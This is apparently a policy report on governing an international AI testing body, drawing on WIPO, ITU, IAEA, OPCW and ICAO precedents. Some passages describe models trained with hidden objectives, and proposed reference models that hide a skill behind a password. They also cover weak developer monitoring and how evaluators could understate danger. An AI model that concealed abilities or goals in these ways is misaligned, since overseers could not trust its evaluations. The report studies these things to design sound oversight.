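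Members would also have to agree on who belonged to the group. Governments might argue for months over whether a company a year behind the leaders counted as a frontier developer. Companies would also know which few delegations to lobby.

**Weighted voting** gives some states more votes than others. The International Monetary Fund ties votes mostly to members' financial shares. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, which lets it block the biggest decisions alone because they need 85%. An AI body could weight votes by capability, for example by counting a country's frontier models or its computing power.

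Suppose 40 members share 100 votes. Half are split equally, which gives each member 1.25. The other half depend on capability, with 25 for the United States, 15 for China and 10 spread among the rest. The United States then has 26.25 votes and China 16.25. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the total, neither country can block it alone, but the other 38 members have only 57.5 votes and need the support of at least one of the two to pass it.

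That looks like a sensible balance, although small changes in the weights would upset it. With 35 capability votes instead of 25, the United States could block everything alone. The weights would need regular revision as the industry changed, and states would fight for power at every revision. Counting models or chips would also give the most votes to the governments with the most reason to keep thresholds high, and would reward states for building more. Weighting votes by the ability to test models would avoid some of this. Even a country with no developer could then gain influence by funding a good public testing institute.

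Neither scheme would make a losing state comply, so the choice of voting rule matters most for texts that states would accept even after voting against them. Reporting rules are the best candidate for majority voting. A government that loses a vote on how to report token budgets has little reason to leave, and evaluators elsewhere can use the rule even if that government doesn't. A threshold would need the agreement of both the United States and China under any voting rule, because only they can apply it to most of the models it is meant to cover.

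## What do great powers do when a standards body goes against them?

A great power that is losing in a standards body can do more than vote against the text. The United States moved the main negotiations on intellectual property out of WIPO in the 1980s, helped defeat a Chinese candidate to lead WIPO in 2020, and left the World Health Organization in 2026. China promoted a new design for the internet at the ITU but failed to get it adopted. Moving a negotiation to another organisation where one expects a better result is called forum shifting. An AI testing body should expect this response first, because the US and China already prefer different organisations for AI.

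### From WIPO to the trade talks

In the early 1980s WIPO's main patent treaty, the Paris Convention, let each country decide what inventors could patent and for how long. India and Brazil, among others, did not grant patents on medicines as products, so their companies could legally copy drugs that American and European companies had patented at home. A government that thought another was breaking the treaty could go to the International Court of Justice, but none ever did.

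Developing countries had a majority at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and wanted looser rules. At a conference that opened in 1980, they asked for wider powers to let local manufacturers use a patent without the owner's consent. The United States objected. The conference met four times and ended in 1984 without a new text.

The US government and a group of American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, then pushed to include intellectual property in the next round of world trade talks, which opened in Uruguay in September 1986. The talks gave them leverage because developing countries wanted to sell more textiles and farm goods to rich countries and had to accept or reject the final package as a whole. The US also used threats, and in 1988 it put 100% duties on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines.

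Ministers signed the resulting agreement, TRIPS, in Marrakesh in April 1994. It requires members to grant patents in nearly all fields of technology, lasting at least 20 years from filing. A country that breaks the rules can face trade sanctions. Some poorer countries had until 2005 to introduce patents on medicines.

The move took almost eight years, so it was a slow way around a blocked committee. TRIPS has also been hard to update. In 2005 members agreed to allow exports of cheap copies of medicines to countries that could not make their own, but the amendment took effect only in 2017. The US, Japan, the EU and others later negotiated a stricter agreement on counterfeiting outside both WIPO and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Parliament rejected it in 2012 by 478 votes to 39, and it never took effect.

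WIPO kept more of its role than one might expect. TRIPS requires its members to follow most of the Paris Convention and of WIPO's main copyright treaty, so rules that WIPO had administered for decades could now be enforced with trade sanctions. Under a 1995 agreement with the WTO, WIPO's staff help developing countries write laws that comply with TRIPS. A year later, WIPO concluded its two internet treaties.

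The US also never tried to move the patent classification or the international application system, which already served American inventors well. A government that disliked an AI body's thresholds could similarly move only the thresholds to another forum and keep using the body's reporting rules.

### Fighting over who leads

In early 2020 Chinese citizens headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, including the ITU and FAO. When Wang Binying, a Chinese deputy director general at WIPO, stood to lead it, the US campaigned against her. American officials accused China of stealing technology and argued that it should not control an organisation that holds unpublished patent applications. China replied that Wang had worked at WIPO for nearly three decades, and accused the US of pressuring smaller states. The US backed Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's intellectual property office,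 whom other governments probably found easier to support than an American.

| Election | Winner | Main opponent | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO, March 2020 | Daren Tang (Singapore) | Wang Binying (China) | 55 to 28 |
| ITU, September 2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (US) | Rashid Ismailov (Russia) | 139 to 25 |
| ITU, November 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (US) | None | 164 of 173 cast |

The WIPO figures are from the committee of 83 states that nominates the director general. The full membership then confirmed Tang.

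The 2022 ITU election came seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to how a stronger rival would have done. Ismailov was a former deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei. In 2026 Bogdan-Martin had no challengers, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. China and Russia may have been content with her or decided they could not win.

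Leaders influence budgets, senior appointments and what reaches the agenda, but they have less influence over technical texts than these campaigns might suggest. WIPO's work on the patent classification and the gene sequence format carried on much as before after Tang took over. China's most ambitious proposal at the ITU was not adopted, even though the secretary-general was Chinese when China made it.

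### "New IP"

The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each connected device an address and moves small packets of data between addresses. In September 2019 Huawei, state-owned Chinese operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to start work on a replacement they called New IP. They argued that IP could not guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery and was badly suited to linking very different networks, such as satellites and factory sensors. New IP would have had addresses of varying length, guaranteed delivery times and more security built into the network.

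The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocol, replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the current design could not evolve to meet these needs. It also warned that a second system would duplicate work and make it harder for networks to connect. Western governments and campaigners also feared that the proposed design would make it easier for states to identify users and cut them off, which Huawei denied.

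The New IP proposal needed agreement in the ITU's study groups and had failed to get it by the end of 2020. The standards assembly, which Covid-19 had delayed until March 2022, did not take it up either. Chinese companies have since put more effort into extending the current protocol. ITU members could not have made anyone install New IP even if they had approved it, and most of the engineers who would have had to build it opposed it.

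An AI body could face a similar proposal about what its tests are for. A 2024 Chinese technical document on the safety of generative AI lists 31 risks for developers to test, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". NIST wants testing to reflect American values. A Chinese delegation could reasonably ask why a common standard should cover hacking but not political content, which an American delegation would almost certainly refuse to include. A body that tested only for dangers both governments recognise, such as attacks on power grids, would avoid some of this argument.

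### Leaving: the WHO and Codex

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. In a joint statement published by the US health department, the secretaries of state and health said the country left because of the WHO's failures during the Covid-19 pandemic and an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". They said all American funding and staffing of WHO initiatives had ended.

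The US withdrawal is less legally settled than the statement suggests. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the US joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it had paid its dues for the current year, and the WHO counts the American dues for 2024 and 2025 as unpaid. HHS itself complains that the WHO has not approved the withdrawal and is claiming compensation from the US. The WHO has left a departure unresolved before. After the Soviet Union announced in 1949 that it was leaving, the WHO listed it as an inactive member, and it came back in 1957.

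The US remains a member of Codex because its statutes allow any member of the WHO or FAO to join, and the US has stayed in FAO. The Codex Secretariat is at FAO's headquarters in Rome, so American officials can deal with it without going through the WHO. In 2026, the U.S. Codex Office was still telling the public about planned Codex standards.

The exit is more likely to affect the science. Before it took effect, Neal Fortin, a food law specialist at Michigan State University, wrote in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation* that American scientists had often led the expert committees that FAO and the WHO run jointly. He expected the EU, Russia and China to gain influence without them. One of his examples was a finding that the food colouring titanium dioxide is unsafe, which could close foreign markets to American products.

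That worry is reasonable, but these experts serve as individuals, so an American university scientist could probably still take part. A US Food and Drug Administration official, like the one who chaired JECFA's meeting in 2015, would find it harder because the WHO helps run the committee. The US has kept its vote on residue limits but made it harder for its own officials to help calculate them.

Two weeks before it left the WHO, the US government announced that it would leave 66 other international organisations, but FAO, WIPO and the ITU were not on the list. American companies use patents and radio frequencies every day, so they would lose something if the US left the organisations that administer them. Few would yet lose anything if it left an AI testing body.

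### Rivals have usually kept working together

The US and the Soviet Union cooperated in the ITU throughout the Cold War because each country's radio transmitters could interfere with the other's. In late 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, both took part in the Geneva conference that set aside the first large blocks of frequencies for satellites.

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined WIPO's international patent application system in 1978. The Soviet patent office became one of the offices that search earlier inventions for applicants, under the same rules as the American one. In Codex, communist Hungary took over the committee on methods of analysis and sampling in the early 1970s, and Hungary still hosts it. That committee decides how laboratories should test food, so its work is probably the closest Cold War equivalent to a shared test protocol.

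Cooperation sometimes failed even when the subject was technical. In 1965 and 1966 the ITU's radio committee tried to choose a single colour television system for Europe. France and the Soviet Union had already agreed to back the French system, most Western European countries preferred a German one, and Europe ended up with both. The two systems worked about equally well, but each government wanted to help its own industry and its allies.

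In 2019 the US put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which unintentionally disrupted cooperation on standards. American companies held back from standards meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technical information there might have broken the law. This left Huawei with more influence over the standards, and in June 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could take part again. An AI body would need a similar exemption early on, because an American engineer who explains a hacking test to Chinese colleagues could face the same kind of restriction.

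Some contact on AI also continues. In November 2026 Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an ITU initiative on trust and identity for AI agents, went to a conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen to learn how Chinese agents could work with systems built elsewhere. She said China and the United States "absolutely need constructive cooperation", according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Days earlier, the US government had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems.

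### What the US and China have agreed on AI

The two governments started these talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). In September, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that each side announced the agreement in its own statement on 26 September.

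The two accounts agree on substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. More importantly, the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

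In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao said the alert channel did not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they shared some vulnerabilities. He thought they would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. An agreed classification would be a useful start for a testing body, because the two governments would have to decide together which AI behaviour was dangerous enough to report.

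Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have a mixed record. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the AI plan also leaves out companies. This is a serious gap because a developer would often know about an incident before its government did.

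On 10 November, before the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The AI result Bessent presented the next day was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not announce anything on testing, so it is unclear whether the exchange happened. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military promise would work.

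Even a successful exchange of best practices would be a modest step, because China can already read the Network's published guide to testing. Sharing tasks, or results on unreleased models, would be a much bigger step, but the two sides would not gain equally from it. American testers can download many of the best Chinese models and test them without asking. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and published critical results. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights private.

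### What each government says it wants

The US supports talks on AI but opposes any global authority over it. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). Two days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that there was no case for pausing AI or limiting it through new global structures, and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). He also wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

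American officials see their country's AI lead as a protection. AsiaOne reports that Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. US agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and they think the Chinese government probably knew. These beliefs give the US government an understandable reason not to give Chinese officials a say in how it tests American models.

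China says it takes AI safety seriously and calls the copying accusation groundless. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). According to China's account of the Washington talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that China and the US continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. But Lim and Kok write that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed, said China sees the main problem as a "zero sum" American attitude, in which the US wants to widen its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department gave China another reason to think so by tightening restrictions on its access to advanced chips.

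Each position also suits the government that holds it. China can expect many friendly votes in a UN body, and because its models are behind, it would lose less from common limits. The US has the strongest models, so it would give up the most by accepting rules that others wrote. Both governments may still be sincere about safety, but a testing body would have to offer each of them something either way.

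### What an AI testing body should expect

The US and China would probably try forum shifting first because both have other groups to work through. The US has the Network and is building other groups of friendly countries. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington and promoted partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to global rules, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China has WAICO. Either government could start by sending its best testers and drafts to its own group without breaking a treaty.

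The US would be more likely to move first. In the 1980s it had to persuade more than a hundred countries to accept new rules, which is why the trade talks took so long. With AI tests it would need to persuade only a few allies and the main American developers, which it already works with, and it could do that in months.

A fight over the leadership would come later, if at all, because governments campaign hard for posts that already matter, and a new body would have a small budget and little authority. It would start sooner if the staff held secret tests or could see unreleased models, for much the same reason that unpublished patent applications became an issue in 2020.

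China would be more likely than the US to promote a rival design from inside the body, because it is more willing to work through bodies where every state has a vote. Leaving would probably be the rarest response. A government that distrusts the body can decline to join, and one that has joined can stop sending experts, which is easier than a formal exit and attracts less attention, so the secretariat might not notice until it stopped receiving drafts.

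The body could prepare for forum shifting by making its texts easy to use elsewhere. TRIPS incorporated much of the Paris Convention because negotiators found it simpler to adopt an existing text than to write a new one. If the Network and WAICO used the same report template, evaluators could still compare American and Chinese results.

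## Could a treaty body keep tests secret and get access to unreleased models?

A treaty body could protect secret tests if it let very few people see them, but no treaty gives anyone the right to test an unreleased AI model. WIPO, the ITU and Codex offer little guidance because they publish most of their technical texts and do not run tests like these. WIPO holds unpublished patent applications, but it normally publishes them after about 18 months. Arms control offers better precedents. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons certifies national laboratories, and an AI body could likewise certify testing institutes without holding all their tests.

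### What evaluators need

Some test tasks are dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon covers the steps where real attempts go wrong, so its questions and answers amount to a troubleshooting guide. A hacking test may contain unfixed software flaws. Harmless tasks should also stay secret, because one leak could spoil a test that took months to build.

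Treaty bodies usually send their papers to every member, so the risk of a leak grows with membership. Suppose, for illustration, that each government holding a test has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with the Network's ten members, 32% with WAICO's 38 and 85% with 190. A government whose own developers were about to take the test would have a motive to pass it to them.

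The access an evaluator needs depends on the test. Anyone can pay for ordinary use of a model after release, but testing for dangerous abilities requires access before release and with safeguards off, as AISI had for Zero Energy. Finding hidden tendencies may also require access to the model's weights and training data. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

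Deeper access also exposes more of what a competitor or spy would want. A developer might accept that risk with a few vetted officials from one government, but it would be much warier of a treaty body, which normally recruits from as many member states as it can.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for running tests. At the median cost of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. Larger token budgets would cost more, and hosting an unreleased model on secure machines would cost far more. Developers often help with the cost. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. A treaty body should pay for its own tokens, because a developer that donated them could limit a test by giving too few.

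Qualified people are harder to recruit. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A body that assessed five developers four times a year in that depth would need about 12 full-time evaluators. That is a small team for a treaty organisation, but developers compete for the same people and pay much more.

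### Access now depends on the developer

In August 2024 the US institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. AISI also relies on developers' cooperation, since no British law requires them to hand over a model.

METR's work is the clearest public evidence of how valuable such cooperation is. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

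In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded from the public version.

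METR saw much more for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, but could decline any request. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

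Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence behind that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what it covered.

The public and private evidence differed significantly. In August, Anthropic's public report said its research had sped up by a factor of less than two. Brinsa writes that the unpublished version called it plausible that the company had already passed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

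Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because a public guide to faster AI research could do real damage. Still, METR got far deeper access in November than in October but could publish a smaller share of what it saw. A treaty body would probably face the same trade-off, and its members would have to accept verdicts based on evidence that only the evaluators had read. Governments that suspect each other of stealing AI technology would find that hard.

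In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time, and that METR is too small and too close socially to the people it assesses. The first objection is more serious for a treaty body, which could hire more staff and set stricter conflict-of-interest rules but could not by itself stop a company from withdrawing access.

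### Where the law gives a right of access

The EU has the broadest power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code, if documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. They apply to models on the EU market, so they do not clearly cover a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it could in principle choose an institute that a treaty body had certified.

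China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the testing concerns political content. Providers must also give inspectors technical help. The rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public in China. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state test their models.

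A legal right may also go unused. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

### How the nuclear agency protects secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so its inspectors learn a good deal about how sensitive facilities work. Its standard inspection agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to share details only with staff who need them. It needs a state's consent to publish even summaries of that state's nuclear material. A state can also keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them only there. A later addition to these agreements allows "managed access", in which the host may, for example, cover equipment,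 provided inspectors can still do their job.

An AI developer could keep a model on its own servers and let inspectors test it there. This would protect the model, but the developer could record every task the inspectors sent. The IAEA mostly has to protect the inspected party's secrets from everyone else, whereas an AI evaluator also has to keep its tests secret from the developer.

The IAEA's rules have not prevented leaks. The agency sends its reports on Iran in confidence to the 35 states on its Board of Governors, and news agencies often quote the reports the same day. In 2012 hackers published experts' contact details from an old IAEA server.

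In June 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, accusing them of reporting falsely on its nuclear work and disclosing information too early. The accusation may have been a pretext. The IAEA defended the inspectors and their report, but its agreements let a state refuse particular inspectors. A government could use the same right under an AI treaty to remove an evaluator who found something embarrassing about one of its companies.

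### One round of the chemical weapons tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and relies on national laboratories to analyse samples from its inspections and investigations. To qualify, a laboratory must pass proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds about twice a year. OPCW (2026) reports the results of the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026.

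A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and added seven chemicals for the other laboratories to find. Several were by-products or remains of weapons, and far less dangerous than the weapons. Thiodiglycol, for instance, forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Twenty-five laboratories took the test for a grade, and five more took it as a trial.

Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* says a laboratory typically gets six samples and has 15 days to work out what is in them. A British scientist quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* said the 15 days run from opening the samples to reporting the result. In the 58th test, a Spanish laboratory reviewed the reports. OPCW staff then discussed the draft results with the participants, who had two weeks to comment.

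| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More than the laboratory missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

To score, a laboratory must name the right chemical and provide sufficient data to support it. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but did not provide sufficient data for any of them, so it scored zero and got a D. False findings can lead to a lower grade. In the 53rd test, according to OPCW (2023), a laboratory got an F for incorrect data on a chemical that did not count towards the score. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before it can take the next test.

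Laboratories in China, Iran, Russia and the United States all got an A in the 58th test. Governments that disagree about much else can evidently let their laboratories take the same technical test and let the organisers publish the grades.

To keep its OPCW designation, a laboratory must have outside accreditation, normally take a test every year, and score at least two A's and a B in its last three tests. If it falls short, the OPCW suspends it or withdraws its designation and sends it no more real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. Judging by their recent grades, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. OPCW (2019) listed 22 laboratories in 18 countries, also with four suspended.

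The organisers need to keep the samples' contents secret only until the round ends, when they publish them. They can even reuse a chemical. *A review of spiking chemicals* (Johnson and Norman, 2017) identifies several that appeared more than once in the first 40 tests. A laboratory that knows thiodiglycol is a likely candidate still has to detect it, but a developer that knows an AI task can train a model to solve it.

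Extending the scheme to a new danger has been slow. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016. Ten years later, it had just finished its second trial test, on ricin, and had no official test (OPCW, 2026).

Secrecy is harder to keep in real investigations than in practice rounds. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on which case, and all of them sign confidentiality agreements, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. In 2018, after someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister publicly claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different agent from the one Britain blamed. The laboratory said its contract prevented it from confirming or denying this, and the OPCW's director-general sharply rebuked Russia, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018).

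The director-general explained that a chemical used to make BZ came from a control sample the OPCW had included to check the laboratory's work. Russia had exposed part of a secret quality check and presented it as evidence. That same week, Dutch officials caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car park. An AI body with Russia, China or the United States as a member should expect similar attempts on any secret tests it holds.

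### The same scheme for AI testing institutes

An AI secretariat could certify national testing institutes by having them test reference models, which are models whose abilities the organisers already know. One might be a freely available model with extra training in a particular kind of hacking. Another might have the same skill but hide it unless the prompt contains a password, and others would have no extra training. Each institute would run its own secret tests on the same set of models and report by a deadline what each one could do, with logs as evidence. A correct finding without logs would score nothing, and a false alarm would count heavily against the institute.

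The secretariat would hold the reference models and the answers only until the round ended, and it would never need to see the institutes' tasks. If hacking skills were too dangerous to distribute, it could plant harmless skills in the models that are as hard to uncover, such as fluency in an invented programming language. The OPCW's use of by-products follows similar logic. Harmless skills would test whether an institute could bring out a hidden ability, but not whether its biology questions were good.

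Institutes could also test some released models with nothing planted in them. Nobody would know the right answer in advance, but if nine institutes found that a model could break into a hardened network and the tenth did not, the secretariat could ask the tenth to explain. The Network has already found flaws in testing methods this way in its joint exercises.

The OPCW's pass mark would probably be too strict at first. Suppose a round has seven planted abilities and an institute has the same independent chance of finding each one.

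| Chance of finding each ability | Chance of an A | Chance of keeping its status over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 36% |
| 95% | 70% | 72% |
| 98% | 87% | 93% |

An institute that missed one ability in ten would usually lose its status. AI test results vary more from run to run than results from chemical instruments, so an AI body might start with a lower pass mark.

When a developer had a new model ready, it would give access to two certified institutes, following the chemical weapons treaty, which requires at least two laboratories to analyse a sample. The institutes would send the secretariat their verdicts and a summary of their methods. Test tasks go out of date faster than the rest of the standards, but the institutes could replace them as soon as models beat them, without waiting for an assembly to approve the new ones. The reference models would need regular replacement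 too, because an institute that can test last year's models may not be able to test this year's.

Certification would not oblige developers to take part, so governments would still have to require access by law or persuade developers that an evaluation by a certified institute was worth having. Developers might find it worthwhile if one set of tests satisfied several governments.

### Rival states and members without an institute

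A proficiency test measures an institute's skill but not its honesty. The institute would know when it was being graded and, later, whose model it was testing. It could help a company from its own country without falsifying anything, because a small token budget or a few half-hearted attempts would produce a reassuringly low score. It could also exaggerate the danger of a rival's model. CAISI's critical results on DeepSeek may well be accurate, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to want a second opinion.

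Chemists can send parts of the same sample to two laboratories and compare the answers. The AI equivalent would be to give two institutes the same version of a model, with a minimum budget and number of attempts. One institute should be foreign. The United States would almost certainly refuse to let a Chinese institute test an unreleased American model, and China might refuse the reverse, but both might accept a third country. Singapore is a plausible choice because it has experience with the Network's joint tests, and its chemical laboratory already holds OPCW status, as do American and Chinese laboratories. Its AI institute would still need each developer's permission.

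Most members would have no institute. Only 24 of the OPCW's 193 members have a designated laboratory for these samples, and none is in Africa. The OPCW has trained African and Latin American laboratories and pairs newcomers with experienced ones, but progress is slow. In the 58th test, trial participants from Kenya and Tanzania scored three and zero out of seven, respectively. Nigeria and South Africa did much better, with a B each.

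Members without laboratories seem to accept this arrangement, perhaps because chemical weapons are banned for everyone and no company's sales depend on the result. They might be less willing to accept it if an institute in a rich country could decide which AI models reached their markets. Training would help over time, but publishing every institute's grades by name, as the OPCW does for laboratories, would help sooner because governments without their own testers could judge which institutes to trust.

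## Which treaty procedures revise technical rules fastest, and would they suit AI tests?

The fastest procedure lets experts choose without a vote of states. Twice a year, WHO advisers meet for a few days and recommend strains for the next influenza vaccines. Governments still decide under the treaties on shipping, aviation and the ozone layer, but changes to technical rules can bind members without each one ratifying them. These changes usually take eight months to two years, which is fast enough for AI reporting rules and some thresholds but too slow for most test content.

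### Shipping: an amendment passes unless enough states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, maintains the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). States adopted amendments to the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force. Each needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, so a government could delay a change it didn't oppose by failing to submit its acceptance. IMO's *Conventions* explains that as more states joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to take effect.

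The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds the parties on a set date unless enough of them object. For most of the technical annexes, the parties have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if IMO's safety committee chooses. The amendment fails only if objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends, so the wait is at least 18 months.

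In November 2014, for example, the committee required shippers to verify the weight of packed containers. According to the legal database i-law, the rule took effect on 1 July 2016, about 19 months later. Urgent rules don't take effect much sooner. The ship security rules adopted in December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, took effect in July 2004.

IMO has since chosen to go slower. It normally brings SOLAS amendments into force together every four years, so that shipowners face fewer changes. Amendments adopted in May 2016 and May 2018 both took effect on 1 January 2020, 43 and 19 months later. Tacit acceptance also doesn't cover the treaty that created IMO. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, one set of changes to that treaty took nine years to enter into force, from November 1993 to November 2002.

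An AI treaty could easily copy the rule, but it would need a substitute for the tonnage test. If the substitute counted computing power, the United States could probably block any amendment alone. States can also attract whatever the test counts. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have close to half of the world's tonnage on their registers, mostly because foreign owners register ships there.

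### Aviation: a council adopts, and states can file differences

Ho and colleagues named the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) among their models for an AI standards body. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention. Its 193 members elect a Council (36 seats until an expansion in 2026), which adopts changes by a two-thirds majority. A change takes effect unless a majority of all members register disapproval.

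The ICAO Council adopted a change to the rules for international helicopter flights on 18 March 2024. Members had until 22 July to disapprove, and the change applied from 28 November, eight months after adoption (ICAO, 2024). A change to data messages between aircraft and the ground followed a similar timetable in 2026, from 10 April to 26 November, according to *Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol II* (CAAF, 2026), a notice from Fiji's aviation authority.

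The work before adoption takes longer. ICAO says a proposal typically needs about two years to reach adoption. One minor change, which followed from a new definition of "meteorological authority", took three years, from first review in November 2022 to application in November 2025. Of those 36 months, 17 came after the experts' final review, according to the dates in ICAO (2025). Only 74 states replied to the consultation on the change.

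A state that cannot follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members. Filing these differences lets a standard go ahead without forcing every state to comply, and lets pilots find out where local rules depart from it. The system depends on states reporting honestly and consistently. An ICAO review found that the organization's documents needed to be clearer about what counted as a difference.

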